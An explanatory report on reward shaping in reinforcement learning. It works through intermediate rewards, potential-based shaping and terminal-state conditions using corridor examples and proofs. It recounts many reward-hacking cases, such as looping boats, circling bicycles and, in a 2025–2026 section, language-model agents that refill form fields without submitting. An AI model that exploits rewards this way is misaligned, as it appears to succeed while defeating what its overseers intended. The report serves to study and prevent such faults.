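# Designing and reproducing intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning

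## What intermediate rewards are and why they are added

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. An intermediate reward is any reward the program receives for events before the final outcome of its task. A chess program might receive a small reward for capturing a piece, in addition to the reward for winning, and a walking robot might receive a small reward for each centimetre it moves forward. Designers add such rewards mostly because the final outcome comes too rarely, or too late, for the program to learn much from it. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017), an encyclopedia entry, traces the technique to animal training and describes it as a way to make a problem easier to learn.

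### The working parts

The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each step the agent is in some state s, such as the position of the pieces in a board game or the angles of a robot's joints, and picks an action a. The environment then produces a reward r and a new state s′. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent picks actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task and ends when the agent enters a terminal state, after which it receives no more reward.

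The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

Many algorithms work by keeping value estimates, which are running guesses of the return. V(s) is the guess for a state, and Q(s, a) is the guess for taking a particular action in that state. The value of a terminal state is always zero, a convention that Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, write into their definitions and that matters for several later results. After every step, the common algorithm Q-learning corrects one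 estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The bracket is the difference between this sum and the old estimate, and the step size α sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. The update for V has the same form, with V(s′) in place of max Q(s′, a′).

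Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, often with the help of value estimates. They make an action more probable if it led to a high return and less probable if it led to a low one.

Both kinds of method need exploration, because an agent learns nothing about actions it never tries. A simple approach is to take the action with the highest Q most of the time and a random action occasionally. At the start of training, when all Q estimates are equal, this amounts to moving at random.

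### Why a reward at the goal is hard to learn from

Suppose an agent starts on square 0 of a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10. It can step left or right, but stepping left from square 0 leaves it there. Entering square 10 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives 0. A person can easily see that the best policy is to step right ten times.

An agent moving at random needs 110 steps on average to reach square 10. If episodes end after 20 steps, twice the length of the shortest route, about one in 26 succeeds. Doubling both the corridor's length and the step limit reduces this to about one in 470. A wrong step here moves the agent back only one square. If every wrong step sent it back to the start, it would need ten correct moves in a row, which would take 2,046 steps on average. A corridor of twenty moves would take about 2.1 million.

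Until the first success, which may take thousands of steps, every reward and every estimate is 0, so the Q-learning update changes nothing. A policy-gradient learner doesn't change its policy either while every return is 0.

The first success helps less than one might expect. Set α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, start all estimates at 0, and suppose for simplicity that each successful episode walks straight to the goal and that nothing changes between successes. The estimates for stepping right then develop like this:

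| Successes so far | Square 9 | Square 8 | Square 7 | Square 6 | Square 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.450 | 0.101 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.619 | 0.253 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Correct value | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.387 |

Each success moves the credit back one square. Square 0 gets its first non-zero estimate on the tenth success, but that estimate is about 0.0004 and the correct value is 0.387. The agent moves at random on every square the credit has not yet reached. Credit can spread somewhat faster if the agent wanders, because it then crosses the same squares several times in one episode.

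Some algorithms pass credit back over many steps at once. An update based on the whole return of an episode would change the estimates for all ten squares after one success, but it would also credit every pointless detour the agent made on the way. Lu and colleagues illustrate this problem with a soccer player who gets credit or blame only once someone has scored. No way of spreading credit helps an agent that has not yet reached the goal. An intermediate reward can meet both of these separate needs by passing credit back faster and helping the agent discover the goal earlier.

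### Training on R + F, judging on R

The task reward, R, is the reward that defines success. In the corridor, it is the reward of 1 for entering square 10. A shaping reward, F, is an intermediate reward that the designer adds only during training, so the agent learns from R + F. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, describe it as an artificial increment to the task's own rewards, positive to encourage a behaviour or negative to discourage it.

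Suppose F gives a reward of 0.1 for every step to the right. The agent's first move right then raises the estimate for that move to at least 0.05, whichever square it starts from. This can happen on the first step of the first episode, long before the agent reaches the goal.

After training, the designer judges the policy on R alone. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes this using two decision processes with the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor. The original has reward R and the modified one has reward R + F. The agent trains on the modified process, but its performance is judged on the original. A rising total of R + F during training is therefore weak evidence of success. In the corridor, an agent that shuttles right and left for a full 20-step episode collects 1.0 in shaping reward, the same as an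 agent that walks straight to the goal, but earns no task reward.

An intermediate reward can be part of the task reward R or a shaping reward F, and only a statement of what counts as success settles which. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid world with a reward of +10 at the goal and −1 for entering any other square. If the designer cares about short routes, the −1 belongs to R and should still count after training. If the designer cares only about reaching the goal and added the −1 to speed up learning, it belongs to F.

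Ibrahim and colleagues describe reward shaping as a modification that speeds learning without altering the optimal policy. Many added rewards lack that guarantee, so this report uses the term more broadly, for any F added during training, whatever its effect.

### Adding, replacing and redistributing

Adding F is one way to change the signal an agent learns from, and researchers often conflate several of these ways. Bahrpeyma classifies them by what happens to R.

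- Adding keeps R in the signal and puts F on top of it.
- Replacing removes R and trains on something else. In the corridor, this would mean paying 0.1 for each step right and nothing for arrival. Developers of language models do it when they train on the scores of a reward model, a second network fitted to human preferences, because nobody can write down the task reward itself.
- Redistributing keeps the total reward of an episode and moves it to earlier steps. A successful corridor run of 20 steps would earn 0.05 on each step in place of 1 at the end.

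Relabelling, which is closely related to redistribution, changes the goal after the episode ends. If the agent finished on square 6, the algorithm scores the episode as though square 6 had been the target. Bahrpeyma also distinguishes methods that change something other than the reward, such as how the agent selects actions or which tasks it practises on.

Redistribution addresses slow credit assignment but does not help the agent discover rewards, since an episode that earned 0 has no reward to redistribute. Relabelling lets the agent learn from a failed episode, but about a different goal. Replacement removes R from the training signal, so R cannot correct a badly chosen substitute. Bahrpeyma directly applies the theorems about which rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged only to methods that add reward. A method that replaces or redistributes reward needs a separate argument that it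 preserves the optimal policy.

### From pigeons to robots

The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who used it for teaching animals to do things they would almost never do by chance. He rewarded small steps towards the behaviour, each of which made the next likely enough to reward. To get a pigeon to peck at a spot, he first gave it food for turning slightly towards the spot. Once the bird did that often, he withheld food until it moved closer, then until it put its head forward, and finally until its beak touched the spot.

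Robotics researchers took up the idea in the early 1990s. Lu and colleagues credit Gullapalli and Barto with using shaping in 1992 to train a robot to press keys on a keyboard. Mataric (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, trained a group of mobile robots to forage using intermediate rewards for several subgoals and estimates of progress towards them. In both cases, a person had to decide what to reward. Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, instead had the agent practise on a series of easier tasks and learn to predict intermediate rewards for related, harder ones.

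Skinner kept the food the same and raised what the pigeon had to do for it, so behaviour that had previously earned food stopped earning it. The equivalent in the corridor would be to reward the agent for reaching square 2 until it did so reliably, then only for reaching square 4, and so on up to square 10. Most later work in reinforcement learning instead keeps the task as it is and changes the reward, typically by adding an F that stays the same throughout training. A fixed F continues to reward the early steps after the agent has mastered them, so the agent can sometimes keep collecting reward from those steps alone without completing the task.

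### The two questions

Bahrpeyma organises the theory around two questions that also apply in practice: whether a policy that is optimal for R + F remains optimal for R, and whether R + F is easier to learn from than R alone.

In the corridor, the size of F can determine whether adding it changes the optimal policy. Suppose the agent is on square 9, with γ still 0.9 but no 20-step limit. If F is 0.1 per step right, finishing gives a discounted return of 1.1 and stepping back and forth forever gives about 0.47, so the optimal policy still walks to the goal. If F is 0.5, finishing gives 1.5 and stepping back and forth gives about 2.37, so the optimal policy for R + F never enters the goal. In a well-known 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle rider learned to ride in circles for much the same reason.

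Whether an added reward F preserves the optimal policy and whether it speeds up learning are separate questions. An F of zero everywhere preserves the optimal policy but does not speed up learning. An F that changes the optimal policy may still produce a better result when training time is short, because an agent seldom reaches the optimum with or without F. The first question has exact answers, the best known being a theorem about shaping rewards built from a potential, a number that rates how promising each state is. Bahrpeyma finds the theory on the second question more limited and tied to particular constructions.

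## How an added reward can teach the wrong behaviour

An added reward can lead an agent away from its task in a few recurring ways. One is stepping back and forth forever, as in the corridor with F = 0.5. A designer can predict most of these failures by comparing the return from finishing the task with the return from the best alternative.

### Loops that pay on every lap

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, to train a simulated rider to keep a bicycle upright and steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, 2020) cites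 this as an example of a reasonable-looking reward that changed the optimal policy.

Half of every circle leads towards the goal. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained, a rider would earn 60 metres' worth of reward per lap of a circle 60 metres across, because the half that leads away is not penalised. Riding straight to the goal would earn 1,000 metres' worth, once. The circling rider would pass that total on its 17th lap, after a little over 3 kilometres, and would earn more with every further lap.

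The corridor allows an exact calculation with discounting. There is no step limit, F is 1 for each step closer to the goal and 0 for each step away, and G is the task reward for entering square 10. An agent on square 9 can finish, or it can step back to square 8 and return, over and over:

finishing = 1 + G

circling = 0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, circling from square 9 is worth 0.9 / 0.19, or 4.74. Finishing from there is worth 1 + G, so it is better only if the goal reward G is above 3.74. With the corridor's usual goal reward of 1, finishing is worth 2. From square 0, walking straight to the goal is worth 6.90, while walking to square 9 and then circling is worth 7.96. The break-even goal reward is still 3.74 because both policies begin with the same nine steps.

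That figure depends heavily on the discount factor, rising from 48.7 at γ = 0.99 to about 499 at γ = 0.999. Below about γ = 0.62, finishing gives a higher return than looping even if the goal gives no reward, because the loop's later rewards are discounted too heavily. The size of the loop has far less effect. Walking five squares back and five forward lowers the figure from 48.7 to 47.7.

Without discounting, no goal reward is large enough to stop an agent from repeating a loop that earns a net positive reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. It can repeat this before going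 to the goal, and each repetition adds 1 to its total whatever the goal reward is, so it does best to postpone the goal forever.

Giving a reward of −1 for each step away from the goal removes the gain from looping. At γ = 0.9, the loop from square 9 then has a value of −0.53. Potential-based shaping generalises this idea.

The loop of behaviour that an added reward teaches can be very short. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts a case from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) in which a soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the same fault as switching between touching and not touching the ball. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, touching the ball on every second step forever is worth about 50 times the reward for a single touch, so a touch reward of 0.02 is enough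 to match a reward of 1 for scoring a goal immediately.

The best-known loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-race video game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) presents the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. But OpenAI says the game does not directly reward progress around the course, and the agent trained only on the score. The score therefore replaced the task reward rather than adding to it, though the rewards from the loop add up in the same way.

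Whether an agent can keep gaining reward by repeating a loop also depends on the environment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases from machine-learning researchers, that the boat would probably not have circled if the track had no lagoon. They also report a case from a StarCraft II benchmark in which agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. When the enemies were Protoss, a race whose shields regenerate, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing the units off. Enemies that do not heal can take only a limited amount of damage, so the same reward creates no such loop.

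### Step penalties that make ending early attractive

Designers often add a small penalty per step to encourage short routes. In the corridor, suppose the penalty is p, the goal reward is still 1, and the agent can quit at any time. Quitting immediately gives a return of 0. Without discounting, walking straight to the goal gives 1 − 10p, so quitting is better once p exceeds 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted goal reward is 0.387 and the ten penalties total 6.51p, so the threshold for p falls to about 0.06. Few tasks let the agent quit directly, but a fall or crash that ends the episode has the same effect.

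Even a much smaller step penalty can mislead an untrained agent. With p = 0.02 and no discounting, the straight walk earns 0.8, while quitting earns 0. An agent that moves at random needs 110 steps on average, so it earns an average of 1 − 2.2 = −1.2. Quitting is better for that agent, and once it quits every time, it no longer gathers the experience that would teach it to walk straight. A penalty for quitting would have to exceed 1.2 to make quitting worse than moving at random.

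### Survival bonuses that make stalling attractive

A bonus for every step the agent takes has the opposite effect. If the bonus is b, stalling forever is worth b / (1 − γ), while finishing from square 9 is worth b + 1. Stalling is worth more if b is above (1 − γ) / γ, which is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. In a long task, a bonus of about a hundredth of the goal reward is therefore enough to make the agent avoid the goal.

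A reward that looks like a penalty can contain a bonus of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), which collects solutions to a competition on walking with a simulated skeleton, describes a team whose agents stood still because the original reward penalised not moving too lightly. The team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, so standing still earned a slightly negative reward, while moving at the correct speed still earned 10. The team's other additions were all penalties, because its agents had pursued positive ones for their own sake. The 10 for correct walking matters because a reward made up only of penalties would have encouraged agents to fall early.

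Even a tiny bonus can draw agents away from the intended task. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes a team sport on skates in which agents received a reward of 2 per point scored. The developers also wanted to see skating on the walls, so they gave the ball carrier up to 0.003 per step for it, depending on height. The agents stopped playing and skated on the walls. An agent needs 667 steps at the very top to collect as much reward as one point gives. Whether wall skating is worth more than scoring depends on the discount factor γ. Endless skating at the top is worth 0.3 at γ = 0.99 and 3 at γ = 0.999. The developers explain that the wall reward was more immediate, and that an agent can settle on such a reward even if scoring would have earned more in the end.

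Rewarding the agent for how far along it is at each step has the same fault as a survival bonus, because an almost finished task keeps paying. Rewarding only the change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), seems safer. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which concerns rewards for robot manipulation, argues that it isn't. Adding up the discounted changes over an endless episode gives

return = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) [ Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + … ]

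The starting value is fixed, so the agent maximises the levels of progress it passes through, and the paper concludes that the agent will hurry to a high level and stay there. That conclusion is too strong for a task that ends at the goal, because an agent waiting at a progress of 0.9 receives 0 per step but would receive 0.1 for finishing if the goal counts as 1. Waiting becomes attractive if the progress score peaks short of the goal, because the last step then reduces the total reward. A neural network that estimates progress from camera images could easily misplace the peak in this way.

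### Subgoals that outbid the goal

A reward for a subgoal does no harm if the agent can collect it only once and has to pass the subgoal anyway. It can change the optimal policy if collecting it delays or prevents reaching the goal. For example, suppose the agent starts on square 5 and a coin on square 0 pays S once. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal returns 0.656, while fetching the coin first returns 0.656S + 0.229, which is higher for any S above 0.651. A coin worth 0.7, less than the goal, therefore makes the detour optimal for R + F and reduces the return on R alone from 0.656 to 0.229. If only 12 steps remain, the agent cannot reach both, and without discounting, the optimal policy gives up the goal for any coin worth more than 1.

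Agents so rarely win NetHack, a long dungeon game, that researchers usually train them on the game score, which counts kills, gold and depth. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

Rewarding a subgoal only once doesn't always stop an agent from repeating it. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent received a reward the first time it picked up a piece of metal. It kept dropping the metal and picking it up again, and failed to complete its task within the 100 steps allowed. Repeating the pick-up earned no further reward, so this behaviour was not optimal. One possible explanation is that the agent could not observe whether it had already collected the reward, so the pick-up would look equally promising every time.

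### Why a weak learner can hide the fault

When G = 2 in the circling example, circling is optimal because G is below 3.74. The agent learns under the same settings as in the earlier table of estimates, including γ = 0.9. The table below compares its two options on square 9. The middle column shows its estimate for stepping into the goal, and the right-hand column shows the value its current estimates imply for stepping back, which is 0.9 times the estimate for square 8.

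| Successes so far | Step into the goal | Step back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| 6 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| 7 | 2.98 | 3.17 |
| Correct value | 3.00 | 4.74 |

For the first five successes, finishing is worth more than stepping back, and the agent learns to finish. From the sixth on, stepping back is worth more, but the agent has to try it several times before its estimate for that move reflects this. Until then, the task reward and the total of R + F rise together, so a designer who stopped the experiment at this point would think the reward function works.

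Many exploits also take skill. An agent cannot ride in circles until it can balance, and the boat had to time its turns to the reappearing targets.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the effect of capability directly. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards, then measured their performance on the true reward. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine faulty rewards. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

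In one of the traffic tasks, the true aim was a short average commute, but the faulty reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the car on the ramp was stuck.

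Training time also mattered. In Riverraid, one faulty reward gave too little weight to smooth flight. Larger networks did no harm with this reward, but longer training did. Both the faulty reward and the true reward rose at first, and then the true reward fell.

Checking early in training whether the faulty and true rewards were correlated would have missed most of these failures. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes, first for agents less than 1 percent of the way through training and then for the agents with the highest faulty reward. It was positive in most cases at both points, including cases where the true reward fell. The networks were small by today's standards, and most of the nine faulty rewards reweighted or replaced parts of the true reward, so the study is only indirect evidence about added rewards. As in the corridor example, the two rewards agreed early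 in training and the true reward dropped later.

### Exploited rewards in 2025 and 2026

More recent reports describe these faults in language models trained as agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools such as a web browser. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on such training, gives the example of a model that earns reward for each field it fills in on an online form. The model fills in fields repeatedly and never submits the form. The paper recommends making the step rewards conditional on the real goal. This stops the repetition but loses much of the benefit of step rewards, because an agent that has never completed the task goes back to receiving no reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added component gives the model something new to exploit.

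The published values of a reward are sometimes enough to show how a model could exploit it. In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a model to make slide presentations. Each step earned the change in a quality score, plus 0.01 for a successful tool call or minus 0.02 for a failed one, and completing the presentation earned 0.1. Ten successful calls that don't change the slides therefore earn as much as finishing. The paper says this step reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but the theorem it relies on covers differences in a potential, not flat bonuses. Training went well for 200 steps, but a 1,000-step run ended in mode collapse, where a model gives nearly the same output whatever the input. Kumar and Arunachalam attribute this to gradual drift from the original model, so the collapse is only weak evidence against the bonuses.

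*Tev* (2026) keeps partial credit for failed attempts but sets the amounts so that any attempt that passes the final check scores higher than any that fails. An agent that can reliably pass therefore scores higher by passing than by collecting partial credit. When success is uncertain, though, partial credit can still favour the wrong policy. Suppose partial credit can reach 0.5 and passing adds 1. A policy that always stops at 0.45 beats one that scores 1.5 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, since the second averages 0.3. The task reward alone would favour the second policy, because the first never passes.

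*Dream2Reward* (2026) points out that a reward based on estimated progress can stay high after a robot makes a wrong move. Its alternative reward compares each movement with the one expected at that point in a successful attempt. This reduced exploitation of the reward in the paper's experiments.

Stopping a run after the fault appears may be too late. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports on language-model agents that received a dense reward for accurate predictions. Their behaviour collapsed until they predicted everything correctly but did not do the task. Their attempts then scored almost the same, so the differences were too small for the agents to learn from. Over 120 further training steps at the same reward weight, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's choices became more random again, but its earlier behaviour did not return.

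A model can exploit an added reward during training even when that reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a reward of this kind for varied answers. Because a model might still favour variety over correctness during training, the method caps the bonus and gives it only for correct answers.

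## Potential-based shaping and what it guarantees

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned the repair for circling, a penalty for each step away from the goal, into a general rule. The designer rates each state s with a potential Φ(s), and the shaping reward is the discounted change in potential from one state to the next:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding an F of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property known as policy invariance. The designer can choose almost any potential, subject to a condition on how episodes end. The 2025 lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

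Suppose each square in the corridor has a potential equal to its number divided by 10, except that square 10 has a potential of 0 because the episode ends there. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is 0.09 for stepping from square 0 to square 1, 0.01 for stepping from square 8 to square 9, and −0.18 for stepping back from square 9 to square 8.

### The proof

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

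[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later potential, a pattern known as telescoping. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

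The same sum, started from any state s, gives the effect on action values:

Q(s, a) under R + F = Q(s, a) under R − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a given state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. On square 9 of the corridor, stepping into the goal has a correct value of 1 and stepping back has a value of 0.81. Shaping lowers both by 0.9, to 0.1 and −0.09, and the gap between them is still 0.19.

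Klassen presents a second proof, based on the Bellman equation. This equation sets the optimal value of an action equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The right-hand side now contains R + F, and Q* − Φ replaces Q* throughout. This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When γ is below 1, it has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal Q for R + F.

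Shaping shifts the expected return of every policy, optimal or not, by the same −Φ(s) from a given starting state s, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return on R + F also falls exactly 0.05 short on R.

### Why circling no longer pays

Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, because the agent returns to the potential it started from. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), use this as the intuition for the theorem. The same property fixes Klassen's earlier example, in which every step has a reward of −1 and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. If a step in the wrong direction also loses 3, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −4, so the round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping.

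With discounting, the shaping rewards over a lap don't have to add up to zero. In the corridor, going from square 9 to square 8 and back earns −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.171. Repeating this lap forever is worth −0.171 / 0.19 = −0.9, while stepping into the goal is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Finishing is better by exactly 1, as it is under R alone.

A lap can earn a positive shaping reward. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left, so it is −1 on square 9 and −2 on square 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lap from square 9 to square 8 and back earns −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, and repeating it forever earns a discounted total of 1. The agent still gains nothing by circling, because stepping into the goal immediately earns the same shaping reward of 1, plus the task reward. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. Looping doesn't help because shaping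 adds the same total to every policy from a given starting state.

### What can go wrong with any other form

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which training on R + F can produce a policy that is suboptimal for R. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only additive form that is sure to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment or the task reward.

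Shaping rewards that are not potential-based can still be harmless in a given task, although Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take the result to mean that they are always harmful. The corridor's reward of 0.1 for each step right is not potential-based, yet it makes circling optimal only if the goal reward is below 0.374.

The original converse allows for environments in which any state might follow any other, but designers usually know more than that. For example, they may know that a robot on a grid cannot jump across the room, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that the converse still holds with this kind of partial knowledge. Their main condition is that, where a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. The result also requires F to be safe for every task reward and for all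 dynamics consistent with what the designer knows. If the designer knows the task reward and dynamics exactly, other forms of F may be safe, and comparing the returns directly can show whether they are.

Jenner and colleagues also give a way to show that an F is not potential-based, which is to compare the total discounted shaping rewards of two routes that have the same start and end and take two steps each. Any potential gives both routes the same total. From square 5 of the corridor, an agent can go right and then left, or left and then right. If F gives 0.1 for each step right, the first route earns 0.1 and the second earns 0.09 because its step right comes later and is discounted, so no potential could produce this F.

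Leaving out the discount factor and using Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which Parr notes practitioners sometimes do, also breaks the guarantee. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by counting how often a policy is expected to enter and leave each state, with later visits discounted. With γ, the amounts added for entering each state and subtracted for leaving it cancel, so only the potential of the starting state remains. Without γ, the two amounts differ, and whether F is safe depends on the transition probabilities.

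### The grid experiments

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of -1, with no discounting. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise.

The potential was an estimate of the optimal value of each state. An agent that heads for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so the estimate was

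Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves. A move one square closer then earns 1.25 in shaping reward, or 0.25 after the step cost, and a move one square away earns −2.25 in total. They compared Φ₀, half of Φ₀ and no shaping. The halved potential tested an estimate that points in the right direction but is much too small.

In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included the flags collected so far. With n for that number and t for an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, the potential was

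Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag, so each flag earns a subgoal reward of 0.2t and the goal earns the remaining 0.1t. An agent cannot earn the reward for a flag twice, because n never falls. The experiments also included a more finely tuned estimate.

Klassen concludes from the work that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards. But the grids were favourable cases because a person could estimate the optimal value with simple arithmetic.

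### Why terminal states need a potential of zero

No later step cancels the last potential in an episode. Unless that potential is zero, the return contains the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N), where s_N is the episode's final state. That state depends on the agent's actions, so the leftover term can change which policy is optimal.

Grześ illustrates this with a state that has a potential of 0 and two exits. One exit has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

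| | Task reward | Potential | R + F | R + F with zero potential at exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong exit | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Right exit | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

The wrong exit wins whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. Setting both exit potentials to zero restores the correct choice.

F must still be applied on the final step, where it becomes −Φ(s) and cancels the potential the agent has built up. In the corridor, the step from square 9 into the goal therefore has a shaping reward of −0.9, which looks wrong but is needed for the shaping rewards to have the same sum under every policy. In 2010, Grześ proposed setting F itself to zero on the final step, but withdrew the proposal in the 2017 paper because it leaves a term in the sum from the state just before the exit. If policies exit from states with different potentials, the same reversal can happen one step sooner.

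If there is no discounting and every episode ends at a goal, giving all the goals the same potential is enough to preserve the optimal policy. With discounting, the potential of even a single goal can change the optimal policy. For example, if square 10 had a potential of −2, arriving there would add 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 to the return, apart from the constant −Φ(s₀), so the agent would do better never to arrive.

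The condition also explains why survival bonuses cause stalling. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) observes that a constant reward c per step is the same as shaping with the constant potential c / (γ − 1), except on steps into terminal states. A bonus of 0.2 at γ = 0.9 corresponds to a potential of −2. The condition would then require the final step to earn 2, the discounted value of all the bonuses the agent gives up by finishing, but with an ordinary bonus it earns only 0.2.

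In tasks with several agents, a non-zero terminal potential can create a new Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Grześ gives a two-step game for two agents with outcomes of 10, 9 and −10. Without discounting, a potential above 20 on the −10 outcome makes it worth more than the other two, so both agents can settle on it.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves terminal potentials non-zero, giving up the guarantee in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

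### Episodes cut off by a time limit

Training code often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. Grześ requires a potential of zero at that point too. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Müller and Kudenko give the same rule. The 2025 lecture notes subtract the last state's potential from the final reward, which has the same effect.

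If the designer ignores the rule, the agent optimises a different objective, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out. Suppose corridor episodes end after 20 steps and the potential is the square number. Ignoring the constant that both returns share, an agent that waits near the goal and is on square 9 at the cut-off gets a return of 0.9²⁰ × 9, or about 1.09, while one that walks straight to the goal gets only 0.387. Dividing the potential by 10 reduces the return from waiting to 0.11, so walking to the goal is better again.

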